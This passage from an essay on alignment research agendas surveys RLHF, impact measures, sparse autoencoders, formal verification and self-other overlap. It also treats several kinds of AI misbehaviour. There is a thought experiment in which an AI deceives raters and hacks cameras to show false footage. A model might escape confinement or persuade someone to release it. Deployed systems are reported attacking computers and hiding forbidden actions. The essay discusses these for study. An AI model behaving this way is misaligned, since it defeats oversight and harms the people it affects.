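None of this is evidence against the mathematics, because a forty-year project can be sound and still be a poor choice for someone who expects to have nine years. Readers of the MIRI newsletter asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause in AI development, would drop the sort of research that a pause would allow time for. An employee replied that MIRI's leaders had too little hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the work existed. In 2025 another MIRI employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This is a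 colleague's praise for the team's influence on other colleagues, so it is weak evidence that the ideas would make AI safer.

The decision hurt the researchers financially. Abram Demski reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month and had opened an account for small public donations. Several former members applied for money together and received relatively little. Still, work on the subject continued without its main sponsor. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad invited applications for the third conference in a series, with about 35 places, and LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page lists new work from August 2026.

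One argument for continuing agent foundations research is that AI systems may soon do much of the mathematics, so people should have the problems ready for them. This argument was speculative in 2024 and is much stronger now that AI has proved famous conjectures. But those conjectures had already been stated exactly, while agent foundations researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study, according to *Agent foundations*, an essay on the field's methods. Nobody knows whether AI will be as good at choosing definitions as it is at proving theorems. The researchers run few experiments because what they study does not depend on what an agent is made of. It is too early to call agent foundations a dead end, but nobody has yet used it to make a real AI system safer, so it is also too early to compare it to neural networks, which were neglected before they succeeded.

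### Prosaic alignment and learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano, who had written several agent foundations papers, argued instead in the mid-2010s that people might build "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that involves no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He thought alignment researchers should prepare for systems like the ones they already had.

The best-known product of this approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a language model it works like this:

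1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. If answers A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.
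3. The language model then practises writing answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is attractive because people can recognise a good answer without defining one. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought human judgements were too expensive for the method to be practical. In 2017 he and his colleagues used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. Five years later OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained partly by RLHF, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. ChatGPT followed within a year, and RLHF became standard.

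So evidence settled whether the method was practical, but not whether RLHF can align a system more capable than its judges. A reward model learns what people approve of, and if they can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, it will reward both. Christiano expected this problem and saw RLHF as a first step, to be followed by "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. In Christiano's version, AI assistants would break the work into pieces, and in Geoffrey Irving's, two AI systems would debate it.

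*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) argues that this next step never really came, while the first one helped companies race toward AGI. Richard Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and includes himself in the criticism. He sees little difference between the RLHF papers and what a far-sighted researcher would have done simply to make AI more powerful.

Ngo bases much of his case on the history of people and projects. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, justified building larger language models partly by arguing that safety researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined WebGPT, a project to let a model look things up online, after hearing that this would make models more honest. A member of that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". After Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, he helped persuade colleagues there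 to take large language models seriously, then led work on a chatbot trained by RLHF.

Ngo also attacks a common justification for such work, the "overhang" argument. If people hold back one ingredient of progress, such as algorithms, while others build up, progress may be sudden when they add it. Using up the easy gains now would therefore make later progress slower and safer. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up one ingredient after another, each time assuming that something else would limit progress, and that eventually no limit is left.

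Christiano had defended his work soon after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers can't study how training on human feedback fails until it works, and that companies would have adopted it anyway. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was an easy chatbot that anyone could try, when few people had noticed how good language models had become. Ordinary training on examples of good conversations, he thought, would have had much the same effect. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

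Oliver Habryka found this hard to believe. He argued that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that crediting every important event of those years in this way would give a total many times the actual growth.

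The InstructGPT result, Ngo's main technical evidence against Christiano, doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of ordinary training on examples. Ngo cites it to show that RLHF works better, and describes the larger model as having been trained on examples. But the paper's headline comparison was with GPT-3 itself, and InstructGPT had learned from human-written examples as well as from RLHF. Christiano said he had seen direct comparisons of a model trained on examples with a later one trained by RLHF, and that they suggested a real but modest difference. Those comparisons test Ngo's claim more directly, though the two models may have differed in other ways.

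Christiano and Ngo can both be right about the history, however. Christiano estimated the effect of one person, and guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI. If a hundred people each brought powerful AI forward by four days, and their effects added up, the total would be more than a year, though each could truthfully say that their own share was small. To account for this, Ngo proposes that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many people like themselves.

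He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended should not have great power. He also credits Christiano with two good forecasts, that people would approach AGI without deep new insights and that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. Those forecasts and the usefulness of RLHF are vindications, but it is too early to say whether prosaic methods can align systems much more capable than people.

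A comment on Ngo's post shows why a field might drift this way even if everyone means well. A member of ACS, a small research group, said that in early 2023 the group thought of several ways to get more out of language models and deliberately did not pursue them. He wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that the group then had trouble keeping staff and finding money.

### Impact measures

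MIRI bet against deep learning, while Christiano bet on it. Alex Turner's early work assumed a kind of deep learning in which agents learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, but AI then developed differently.

Turner started from the observation that it is hard to tell a machine everything you want. It might be easier to make it avoid any drastic action. His method, attainable utility preservation, counts an action as drastic if it changes how well the agent could achieve other goals. Give the agent N extra goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well it could do on goal i after action a, and Qᵢ(∅) how well it could do after doing nothing. The agent's adjusted reward is then

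R(a) − (λ / N) × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot could take a shortcut by pushing a crate into a corner, from which it can never be moved again. There are three extra goals, on which the robot could score 10, 8 and 6 if it did nothing, and 4, 8 and 2 after the push. The changes are 6, 0 and 4, which average 3.33, and with λ at 0.6 the penalty is 2. If the shortcut is worth only 1 more than a harmless way round, the robot goes round.

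The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so the method penalizes it for doing so. Turner showed that the method worked in tiny grid worlds. Then, in 2020, he and his colleagues reported that it also worked in a larger, more chaotic game. The agent learned to destroy red dots while leaving fragile green patterns alone, although nobody had specified that the green patterns mattered.

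In October 2024 Turner looked back on this work with affection but concluded that it had not yet mattered for AGI. He had expected robots and agents trained in simulated games, but AI systems instead learned from language and picked up human concepts from it. A robot built on such a system might break a vase through clumsiness, but it would be unlikely to think that you wanted the room cleaned even if that meant breaking the vase. Turner thought his penalty might still teach AI agents to ask before doing anything drastic, but added that perhaps just telling them to ask would be enough.

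People stopped needing impact measures for the problem that had inspired them, though nobody had refuted them. Turner judged another of his projects more severely, a set of theorems showing that the best strategies for most goals tend to involve gaining power. He came to think that the papers wrongly treated the reward used in training as the goal an agent ends up with, and he sometimes imagined retracting one of them. This criticism is of the ideas themselves, so it would apply however AI had developed.

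His optimism about instructions now looks a little premature. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, that have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These systems understand ordinary language very well, so understanding what people want does not guarantee good behaviour. This revives the case for some kind of limit on drastic actions, though it doesn't show that Turner's formula is the right one. An agent using it must estimate how each action would affect many other goals, which is easy on a small grid but very hard on the internet.

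### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost support mainly because of test results. They are a tool used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks do what they do.

When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers think this is because a model uses more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across the list. These directions overlap, but the resulting confusion between concepts is tolerable if only a few are present at once.

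An SAE is a small extra network that tries to recover the directions. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, none of them negative, then rebuilds x by adding up one direction dᵢ for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength. Training minimises

|x − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first part punishes bad reconstruction. The second pushes most feature strengths to zero, which is why the method is called sparse.

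A model with two activations might represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (2, 0) could then be the first concept at strength 2, or the first at strength 3 with the other two at strength 1 each, because those two add up to (−1, 0). Both descriptions are exact, but training favors the first because its strengths total 2 rather than 5. Researchers then read the texts that switch a feature on and try to name it.

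Interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) peaked in 2024. Anthropic used them to find millions of features in one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When it turned that feature up, the model talked about the bridge constantly. OpenAI applied SAEs to GPT-4. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported both results, along with doubts about whether the methods would scale. Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls SAEs the field's "hot topic" but reports that few studies had rigorously compared them with simpler tools on a useful task. Most had measured proxies, such as how well an SAE rebuilt the activations.

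Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of the same DeepMind team, made such a comparison in 2025. They tested SAEs against linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold, as Rosenblatt's output units did in 1958. The SAEs did worse than the probes, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

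*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion. SAEs sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do better. They describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they worked harder on the simple alternative. Some people contributed to both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

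The 2026 conference paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data, so good reconstruction was a poor sign that an SAE had found the right features. The example with three concepts shows how this can happen. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their opposites can rebuild every possible pair of activations perfectly, but the model uses only one of the four.

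These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to explore. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE might reveal a concept nobody had thought of. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three succeeded, and SAEs helped, though the successful teams could also use other methods, such as searching the training data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* considers it reasonable to keep working on better SAEs, as long as nobody mistakes hope for future versions for a belief that the current ones are good.

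The change then spread from SAEs to the larger goal behind them, reverse-engineering whole networks. In December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at DeepMind, announced that their team had moved away from that goal and would pick practical problems and measure its progress on them. A year later Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand fully how models work. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

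Lindsey gives several reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text are making good progress. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output. And when a model misbehaves, investigators want to know what it was "thinking". The new tools already support Anthropic's monitoring of its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

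Some of these reasons concern results, and others concern urgency, which would be a reason to change course even if the long-term project were going well. The two teams may have influenced each other or read the same evidence. Either way, a field that chooses problems with quick feedback runs the risk Wentworth described, of working on what is easiest to study instead of what matters most. It is too early to conclude that nobody can fully understand a neural network. The field corrected its enthusiasm for SAEs within about two years, because the decisive comparison took few resources and enthusiasts were willing to make it and publish the result.

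### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification on every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries the program on only some inputs. Somebody writes the specification in logic, somebody writes the proof, and a small, trusted program checks each step. Suppose a function should find the largest number in a list. The specification must require that no number in the list is larger than the answer and that the answer is in the list. Without the second condition, a function that always returns the largest number plus one would meet the specification.

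In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof was the only path to controllable AGI. The usual objection was that proofs take too much labor. The standard example of success was seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and took 20 person-years to verify. At that rate, verifying a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

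AI has begun to weaken this objection. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, an October 2026 post from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes a project with a company called Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, the proofs rule out crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs for any input up to a set size. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because the checker would reject a faulty proof, but people still have to check that the specification matches what they meant.

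Formal verification is a good example of a method with a missing complement. The logic had worked for decades, but it needed more expert labour than almost anyone could afford, and AI now supplies some of that labour. Researchers who still cite seL4 to show that verification can't scale are relying on outdated evidence.

But verifying software is different from verifying a neural network. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and a proof that it does so correctly would not show whether the network lies. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which nobody wrote and which can't be checked line by line against what each part is meant to do.

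Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 hidden units. Each unit is either on or off, so checking every combination separately would mean covering 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Some methods can rule out most of these cases, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

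A faster method tracks only the range of each unit's output, but the resulting bounds can be much too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but from the two ranges alone we can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. In a network with many layers, these errors accumulate until the bounds are too wide to prove anything useful.

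Nobody knows how to write "this answer is honest" or "this plan harms nobody" in logic, and faster proofs would not solve that problem. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI" as a way round it. People would verify each of the network's outputs or plans, rather than the network itself, against a mathematical model of the world and a formal statement of what counts as safe. That might suit a well-understood system such as an electricity grid. For an AI that gives advice or writes to strangers, the model of the world would have to include people, and an error in that model would invalidate the guarantee.

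Verified software can still help alignment in a more limited way, by helping to secure the ordinary programs that control researchers depend on to confine an untrusted model and record what it does. A model can't escape through a memory error that a proof has ruled out, though it might still exploit faulty hardware or persuade somebody to let it out.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

Unlike groups whose chosen idea happened to be neglected, AE Studio deliberately sought out neglected ideas. In 2023 it announced a "neglected approaches" programme, reasoning that several long shots may be worth more than adding one more person to a popular agenda. If ten unrelated ideas each have a 5% chance of working, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. This approach is sensible for an organisation that can tolerate nine or ten failures, as long as its tests can detect a success.

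AE Studio's best-known project, self-other overlap, was inspired by neuroscience studies of people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. The donors' brains responded more similarly to their own pain and to the sight of someone else in pain than other people's brains did. AE Studio's researchers wondered whether an AI that represented itself and others more similarly would be less inclined to deceive.

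Researchers gave a language model pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model and the other about somebody else. They then adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between the activations the two prompts produced. The training included no examples of honest answers.

To test the result, they told each model about a burglar named Bob who wanted to steal the more valuable of two objects and asked which room to look in. They counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the cheap object:

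| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, 27 billion weights | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion weights | 100% | 2.7% |

The effects were large for training that never mentioned honesty. The two larger models lost a little general ability, and the smallest showed no measurable loss. Yudkowsky, who dismisses most alignment proposals, said after a quick skim that this proposal was not obviously stupid, and AE Studio repeated his remark.

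The choice of test is a weakness. Many people would lie to a burglar, so a model that helps him may have become more obedient or more confused rather than more trustworthy. Confusion is a serious possibility because the method could make a model lose track of the difference between "Bob wants the expensive object" and "I want the expensive object." Such a model would name the room with the expensive object and be scored as honest.

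An AI also needs the distinction between itself and others to be useful. If you are thirsty, a helpful robot should bring you water, not recharge its own battery. AE Studio answers that training can preserve the distinction where a task requires it and reduce it elsewhere. The small losses in ability are consistent with that answer, but they don't show that training can do this in a model with strong reasons to deceive. Such a model might also keep its representation of other people in a part of the network that the training did not change.

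The history of SAEs suggests comparing self-other overlap with the best simple alternative, such as training the same models on a similar number of honest answers, and testing it in situations where lying would clearly be wrong. A model organism with a hidden motive to deceive would be a harder test. Until somebody has run such tests, nobody can say whether self-other overlap is a neglected good idea or only makes a model answer honestly when a burglar asks where the valuables are.

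## Signs that separate a neglected good idea from a dead end

Nobody can yet measure directly whether self-other overlap, or almost any other unpopular alignment idea, will work. Its supporters can only point to features that it shares with ideas that succeeded late. Six such features come up often:

1. People neglect the idea for a reason that has nothing to do with its merit.
2. Supporters can name what the idea lacks, and the missing thing is becoming available.
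3. Small versions work, and they improve with more data, computing power or effort.
4. The known objection applies to one version of the idea and not to the idea itself.
5. Supporters make risky predictions that come true.
6. Independent groups keep arriving at the idea. The opposite, a warning, is that they keep failing for the same reason.

Each feature fits at least one idea that succeeded. But a feature is useful only if it is also uncommon among dead ends. When good ideas are rare, ruling out bad ones matters more than catching every good one.

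### Bad reasons and narrow objections

Ideas are sometimes dismissed for irrelevant reasons. Bengio, for example, remembers reviewers saying that people didn't do neural nets anymore. One way to identify an irrelevant reason is to ask whether it would be just as true if the idea were good. Neural networks would have been unfashionable in 2000 whether or not they had a future. A referee gave IBM the same kind of reason in 1988, saying that everyone had rejected statistical translation by 1950.

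Even when people reject an idea for bad reasons, there may be good reasons to reject it. Companies often avoided or dropped expert systems for reasons that had little to do with merit, such as the AI label or the departure of a developer, but the systems also could not learn and were expensive to maintain. Conversely, people had a good reason to ignore diffusion models, because GANs made better pictures at the time, but the idea turned out to be a good one.

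David Block's 1970 reply to Minsky and Papert is an early example of arguing that an objection applies to only one version of an idea. One can check such a reply by listing what the objection assumes and asking whether supporters could give up each assumption and still have the same idea. Minsky and Papert's theorems assumed a single adjustable layer, and a network with more layers is still a neural network. The objection to Cyc was that nobody could write down enough common sense by hand, and Lenat could not give up writing it by hand because that was the whole project.

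This check can mislead in both directions. Supporters of capsule networks could always say that only the 2017 design had failed. And an objection to a whole idea may be wrong. Language models have written working software and proved theorems, although many people thought that no program trained to predict text could ever do anything that required understanding.

### Missing complements

Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the sun. If it does, the nearest stars should seem to move slightly against the more distant ones during the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, nobody detected this movement until 1838, because earlier telescopes were too weak. Astronomers could say that they needed stronger telescopes, though for most of those three centuries they could not have predicted when they would get them.

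Brown and colleagues had a stronger case in 1990. They blamed the earlier failure of statistical translation on slow computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and both problems were already shrinking. Hooker's hardware lottery generalizes this argument. In 1970, by contrast, neural network researchers lacked a training method. Everybody knew this, but people can't forecast an unknown idea the way they can forecast chip prices.

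Lenat could also name what Cyc lacked, which was more knowledge, but his staff added knowledge for decades without the promised breakthrough. So supporters need some reason to think that the missing resource would be enough. They can often test this with little effort by choosing a problem so small that the resource is already plentiful. Mitterreiter and colleagues in effect did this with capsule networks small enough that slow hardware hardly mattered, and the networks still did not work as designed. A similar test of Cyc would have been to enter nearly everything about one narrow subject, then see whether the program could learn the rest by reading.

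### Small versions that work

The essay *Two rules for good research taste* advises researchers to distrust any direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has promise but no impressive results. Its author spent years on Bayesian machine learning, which represents uncertainty by assigning probabilities to many possible models, and came to understand the field well enough to invent new methods, but concluded that it would never work for deep networks. The author had been drawn to the field partly by PILCO, an algorithm that learned to control machines. PILCO succeeded because it tracked its own uncertainty, but its success turned out to be mostly a one-off, as XCON's largely was for expert systems.

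Following the rule would have saved this author several years, but it would also have led people to avoid diffusion models in 2015, when they had elegant mathematics from thermodynamics but produced coloured blobs. The essay also advises building on whatever already clearly works, which in 2000 would have favoured support vector machines.

Steady improvement as resources grow is better evidence that an idea is good than a single success. Language models improved steadily as they grew. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits and then badly on colour photographs, and XCON became harder to maintain as DEC added rules. But nobody can see this improvement unless someone pays for the larger versions, and it may not happen at all while something else the idea needs is missing. In the 1960s, three groups worked for years on networks with hidden layers and saw almost no improvement.

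### Lakatos and risky predictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to explain why good scientists often keep a theory after an observation contradicts it. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep using Newton's mechanics until Einstein offered something better. He was disagreeing with Karl Popper, who had held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong, and that scientists should abandon it when one does.

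Lakatos therefore judged research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of claims. Its supporters refuse to give up these claims, but they may change the auxiliary hypotheses needed to make predictions from them. To predict a planet's position from Newton's laws, for example, an astronomer must also make assumptions about the positions and masses of other bodies. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, the astronomer can keep the laws and look for an unknown body that is pulling on it.

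People could protect any belief forever in this way, so Lakatos added a test. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something that earlier theories and rival programmes do not, and if some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if it stops making such predictions or if they keep failing. The astronomer Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet he had seen in 1682, and it came back in 1758, after his death. In Lakatos's view, Marxists made bold predictions that failed and explained the failures afterwards. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if nobody designed the hard core to explain it. Einstein's general relativity therefore gets credit for explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about.

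By this standard, the scaling hypothesis was progressive in early 2020. Its supporters predicted how far error would fall in larger models, and it fell about that far. Cyc was degenerating, because Lenat kept predicting breakthroughs that did not come.

MIRI's programme is harder to judge. After Yudkowsky's forecast about Go failed, MIRI kept its hard core, the claim that people cannot align deep networks. Lakatos would allow this, but the programme would count as progressive only if it then predicted something about AI systems that other researchers did not expect. Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, has written that his model does not predict that people will get much more advance evidence than they already have. If he is right, the programme could be correct and still have no chance to pass Lakatos's test before the danger arrives.

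The test can also give the wrong answer when evidence is available. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, studied two programmes for explaining differences in average IQ scores between groups. He judged that the environmental programme was degenerating and that the hereditary one was doing better. In 1987 James Flynn reported that children and grandchildren scored well above their own parents and grandparents. Heredity could not explain this, and the environmental programme took the lead.

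Paul Feyerabend had raised the general problem before Urbach's study, in *Consolations for the Specialist*. He argued that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so Lakatos's standard has practical force only with a time limit. But if scientists may wait at all, he saw no reason why they shouldn't wait a little longer. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone, and that scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought that a standard that never guides anyone's choices hardly differs from "anything goes". The problem is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

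Feyerabend's objection is strong against someone trying to judge whether an idea is finished, but weaker against a researcher choosing what to work on next year. The researcher can drop an idea because another now looks better, without deciding whether the first would eventually have worked.

### Independent discovery and repeated failure

An idea is less likely to be just one person's enthusiasm when people who start from different places reach it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several scientists usually make the same discovery independently. Werbos worked out backpropagation in the early 1970s, and several others did so independently by the mid-1980s. Yang Song reached a close relative of diffusion models without knowing about the 2015 work on them.

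Repeated failure is harder to interpret. Group after group failed to train hidden layers or to maintain expert systems, and researchers later solved only the first problem. Several failures for the same reason are grounds for working on that problem or leaving the area, but they are weak evidence that nobody will ever solve it.

### Eight cases compared

The table rates four ideas that succeeded and four that did not do what their supporters hoped. Each rating is based on what a well-informed person could have known at the date given, when the idea was out of favour or not yet accepted. "Partly" means the evidence was mixed.

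| Idea and date | Irrelevant reason for neglect | Complement on its way | Small versions work and improve | Objection to one version only | Risky predictions came true | Independent groups arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded** | | | | | | |
| Networks with hidden layers, 1970 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Statistical translation, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
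| Diffusion models, 2019 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Scaling language models, early 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Failed** | | | | | | |
| Expert systems, 1992 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cyc, 1995 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Layer-by-layer pretraining, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Capsule networks, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

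The successes have nine clear "yes" ratings, and so do the failures. Three failures had an irrelevant reason for neglect, compared with one success. Capsule networks get a "yes" for predictions because they handled distorted digits better than ordinary networks, as their designers had expected. Cyc gets a "yes" for its complement because its stock of knowledge was growing every year.

Several of these ratings are debatable, and we cannot estimate an error rate from eight famous cases. The result also depends on which cases count as failures. Layer-by-layer pretraining scores highest among the failures, but part of it survived in the way developers train language models. If we leave it out and count "partly" as half, the successes average 2.9 signs out of six and the remaining failures 2.3. That difference is small, and the rater already knew how each case turned out.

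Pretraining is the most instructive false positive. The evidence in 2007 correctly favoured deep networks, but it favoured pretraining them just as much, and researchers dropped pretraining within a few years. The signs may therefore be better at identifying a broad direction than a specific method, which makes them less useful to researchers, who have to choose specific methods to work on.

Hidden layers in 1970 are the clearest false negative in the table, a good idea with only one "yes". Independent arrival is the only sign with no clear false positive there, but SAEs might have been one in 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all working on them. The teams read one another's papers, but an outsider could easily have mistaken their work for independent support.

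### Looking for a story in which a proposal fails

Since the signs are so unreliable, it makes sense to look for more direct tests of an agenda. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes one that can be done on paper. He alternates between thinking of a way to train an AI system and looking for any plausible story in which the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule out the proposal, even if it is unlikely, because he wants a method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out.

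He begins with human feedback. An AI system learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos they rate highly. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than its raters do. It gathers influence in ways they cannot recognise, then hacks the cameras to show them false footage that they will like.

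One remedy is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed, as in debate. Christiano responds with a case where all such methods fail. The system may find its model of the world through a search so large that nobody can break it into pieces the assistants could check. That model might then contain information about what some hidden software is doing, with no way for the raters to get at it. They could refuse to use the system, but then they would fall behind competitors who used it.

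Another remedy is to search only for models of the world that people can understand with help. Christiano first imagined this failing because the best model simulated everything atom by atom, with no link to the larger things people care about. He then noticed that this was impossible, since a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a less extreme failure, in which the model was merely alien to people, seemed possible, so he went back to improving the proposal.

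The method is fast because thinking of a failure takes much less time than finding out how a system behaves in practice. It also helps determine whether an objection applies to one version or to the whole idea, since Christiano deliberately looks for objections that apply to the whole idea. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter.

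The same worst-case standard would have rejected many good ideas elsewhere in machine learning. Hinton had a plausible story in which backpropagation got stuck in a local minimum. Nobody could rule this out on paper, but local minima caused little trouble in practice. The standard makes more sense for a system that might do irreversible harm. Even then, a failure story shows only that a proposal is not yet safe to rely on, not that it is a dead end.

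### Asking whether a plan meets the hard part

Soares instead asks whether a plan would solve the hardest part of the problem if it achieved everything its supporters hoped for. He thinks the hardest part is the "sharp left turn", his term for a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have descendants but did not stop them from inventing birth control.

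Soares applies the test to several plans, mostly in imaginary conversations with their supporters, and warns that he may be misrepresenting them. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system aimed at even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, and that truth is much harder to specify than diamond. The plan therefore works only if the hard part is already solved. Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into many narrow services is an attempt to avoid the hard part. Soares thinks this is worth trying but unlikely to work.

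Wentworth's research on natural abstractions passes this test. He suspects the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people might be able to identify the concepts inside an unfamiliar mind. Soares doubts this is true in the way the plan requires, but thinks success would solve a large part of the problem. Soares also supports interpretability research, though he thinks it would address the hard part of the problem only if it succeeded far beyond what most of its researchers are aiming for.

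The test separates how likely a plan is to succeed from how much its success would matter, two judgements that people often confuse. But the results depend on what the judge thinks is hard. Soares imagines a critic, whose views resemble those of Ngo or the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who says that Soares is overconfident about the sharp left turn and that a little cleverness in training may be enough. Someone who agrees with that critic would pass several plans that Soares fails. The test is still useful to people who reject his answer, as long as they first write down what they consider the hard part and then apply the test to their own favourite agenda too.

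### Choosing, trying and stopping

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a much more experimental approach. He sometimes starts from a problem and looks for a method, and sometimes starts from a promising result and works out later what it is good for. He may spend a day on quick experiments, write up the results and the motivation, and send the document to people whose judgement he respects. He says the most relevant criticism at the planning stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded, which raises Soares's question on a smaller scale.

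Perez considers it a red flag if experiments take longer than a day to give a result, or if the first experiment would take a month to set up. He allows exceptions for very good ideas and mentions RLHF as a possible example. ImageNet would also have needed an exception, because it took more than two years to build.

He also describes a common trap, projects that make some progress but never produce a clear result. He avoids it by comparing the project with what else he could be doing. He was once paying contractors to write test questions for AI models, and each batch took about a week. He spent a weekend getting a language model to write them instead, and soon had hundreds of working tests. He dropped his main project at the time because generating tests this way was so much more promising.

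One reader called the approach a recipe for mediocre projects that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that it suits people who think good agendas already exist and need more work, and is wrong for people who don't. That is a fair answer, but newcomers still have to judge whether the existing agendas are good, which is the hardest question. Perez's red flags also favour projects with quick feedback, so anyone who follows them without asking whether a project is important risks the streetlight effect, where researchers choose problems because they are easy to study.

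*Research Taste Exercises* suggests that people who have become attached to one direction take a week or two, every year or two, to list the most promising alternatives and ask what they would choose if they were starting again. It also passes on computer scientist Boaz Barak's suggestion to look for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if solving it would not sound impressive. XOR was such a problem for neural networks.

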